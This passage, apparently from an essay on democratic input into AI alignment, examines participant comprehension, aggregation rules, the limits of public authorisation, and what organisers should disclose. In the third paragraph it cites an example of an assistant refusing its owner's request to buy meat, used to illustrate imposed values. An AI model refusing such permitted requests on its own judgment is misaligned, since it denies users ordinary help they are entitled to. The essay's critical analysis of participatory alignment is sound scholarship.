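The argument from results often uses Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 52 percent chance of choosing it. The majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If a third of them mix up the buttons, that falls to about 66 percent. So someone who cares only about results still has a reason to want task comprehension, but much less reason to want people to be able to describe the count. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes a right answer exists. That assumption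 fits poorly with the usual reason for asking the public, that nobody can be sure what the right values are.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a version of the argument from results when it says that the performance of the 2023 public model points towards more democratic alignment. The model did show less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution. But it would have performed equally well if Anthropic's staff had written the same principles, so its performance is a reason to use those principles without being evidence that the public was in charge.

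Under the argument about imposed values, understanding matters more when people can't avoid the AI. In Steingrüber and Baum's example, an assistant refuses to buy meat. Its owner isn't coerced if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but she may be if that assistant has become the standard way to shop. A research model like the one from 2023 therefore needs much less authority behind it than an assistant that people must use to claim a pension.

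Participants can also understand a rule without accepting it. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a democratic procedure rests on assumptions that also need justifying. For example, all 1,000 participants could fully understand group-aware consensus and still ask who decided to multiply the scores.

Public acceptance alone can't settle what to do with these votes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as public recognition that power is justified, and warns that a system's usefulness doesn't authorise it. But people may recognise a decision as justified because they misunderstand how it was made. Fulay and colleagues raised trust in decisions they had staged, and the Inclusive.AI participants' fairness ratings don't show that they understood the vote.

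### Three claims an organiser might make

| Claim | Comprehension it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Participants said this" | Task | An accurate account of what they saw and pressed |
| "The public prefers this" | Task, plus evidence that misunderstanding the rule or use didn't change the result | A representative sample and a named aggregation rule |
| "The public authorised this" | Task, rule and use, before the vote | Power to decide, and a way to withdraw consent |

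OpenAI's 2025 survey and the CoVal dataset report how participants ranked replies and rated criteria, so they mostly support claims of the first kind. Even a modest claim can be wrong. If a tenth of participants reversed the scale, it would still be true that participants rated a criterion −4, but they may not want the model to avoid what it describes.

Some organisers have described their results too broadly. The Collective Intelligence Project described the results of its 2023 exercise with OpenAI as a ranking of the risks that most worried the American public. Anthropic called its list a "public constitution", although it had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. It would have been more accurate to call it "a constitution drawn from the votes of 1,002 Americans familiar with generative AI".

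Anyone reporting what the public prefers should also name the voting rule, because another rule could give a different result. In the earlier example of three chatbot replies, most annotators liked the direct answer best, but the balanced one won under the Borda count. Even though nobody had misunderstood anything, "the public prefers the balanced answer" would be an incomplete report of that vote.

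The published accounts of these exercises don't claim that the public authorised the results, though the word "constitution" may suggest that it did. Such a claim would be hard to defend. OpenAI set some proposals aside after its 2025 survey, so its staff had the final say. A participant who thinks she is giving advice hasn't authorised anything, however well she understands the scoring. 1,000 people also can't authorise a rule for millions of users unless those users have given them that power.

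A single well-run vote is also not enough for authorisation. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on who takes part at each stage, which design decisions they can influence, and how their input affects the outcome. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that people must be able to revoke their consent once a system is in use. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using AI-assisted summaries of opinion to help people find a direction, and would not make them binding at all.

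If the 320 people misunderstood only the scoring, the organiser can still report what participants said. She can also say what the public prefers if her sample is representative and the list barely changes after people revise their votes. She can't say that the public authorised the list, because a third of the voters didn't know how it would be produced. Nobody has established what pass rate would be high enough to support that claim, so she would have to justify any number she chose.

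### What a report should disclose

1. The explanation participants saw, the exact check questions, and how many people chose each answer, broken down by group.
2. What the organiser did with the votes of people who failed, and whether she decided this before seeing the votes.
3. How many people she excluded, how many votes people revised, and any weights she used.
4. The results with and without the people who failed, naming every statement whose place on the list changed.
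5. The aggregation rule, any cut-off, and every later edit.
6. Who had the final say, which results they set aside and why, and who checked the work independently.
7. Which of the three claims the organiser is making.
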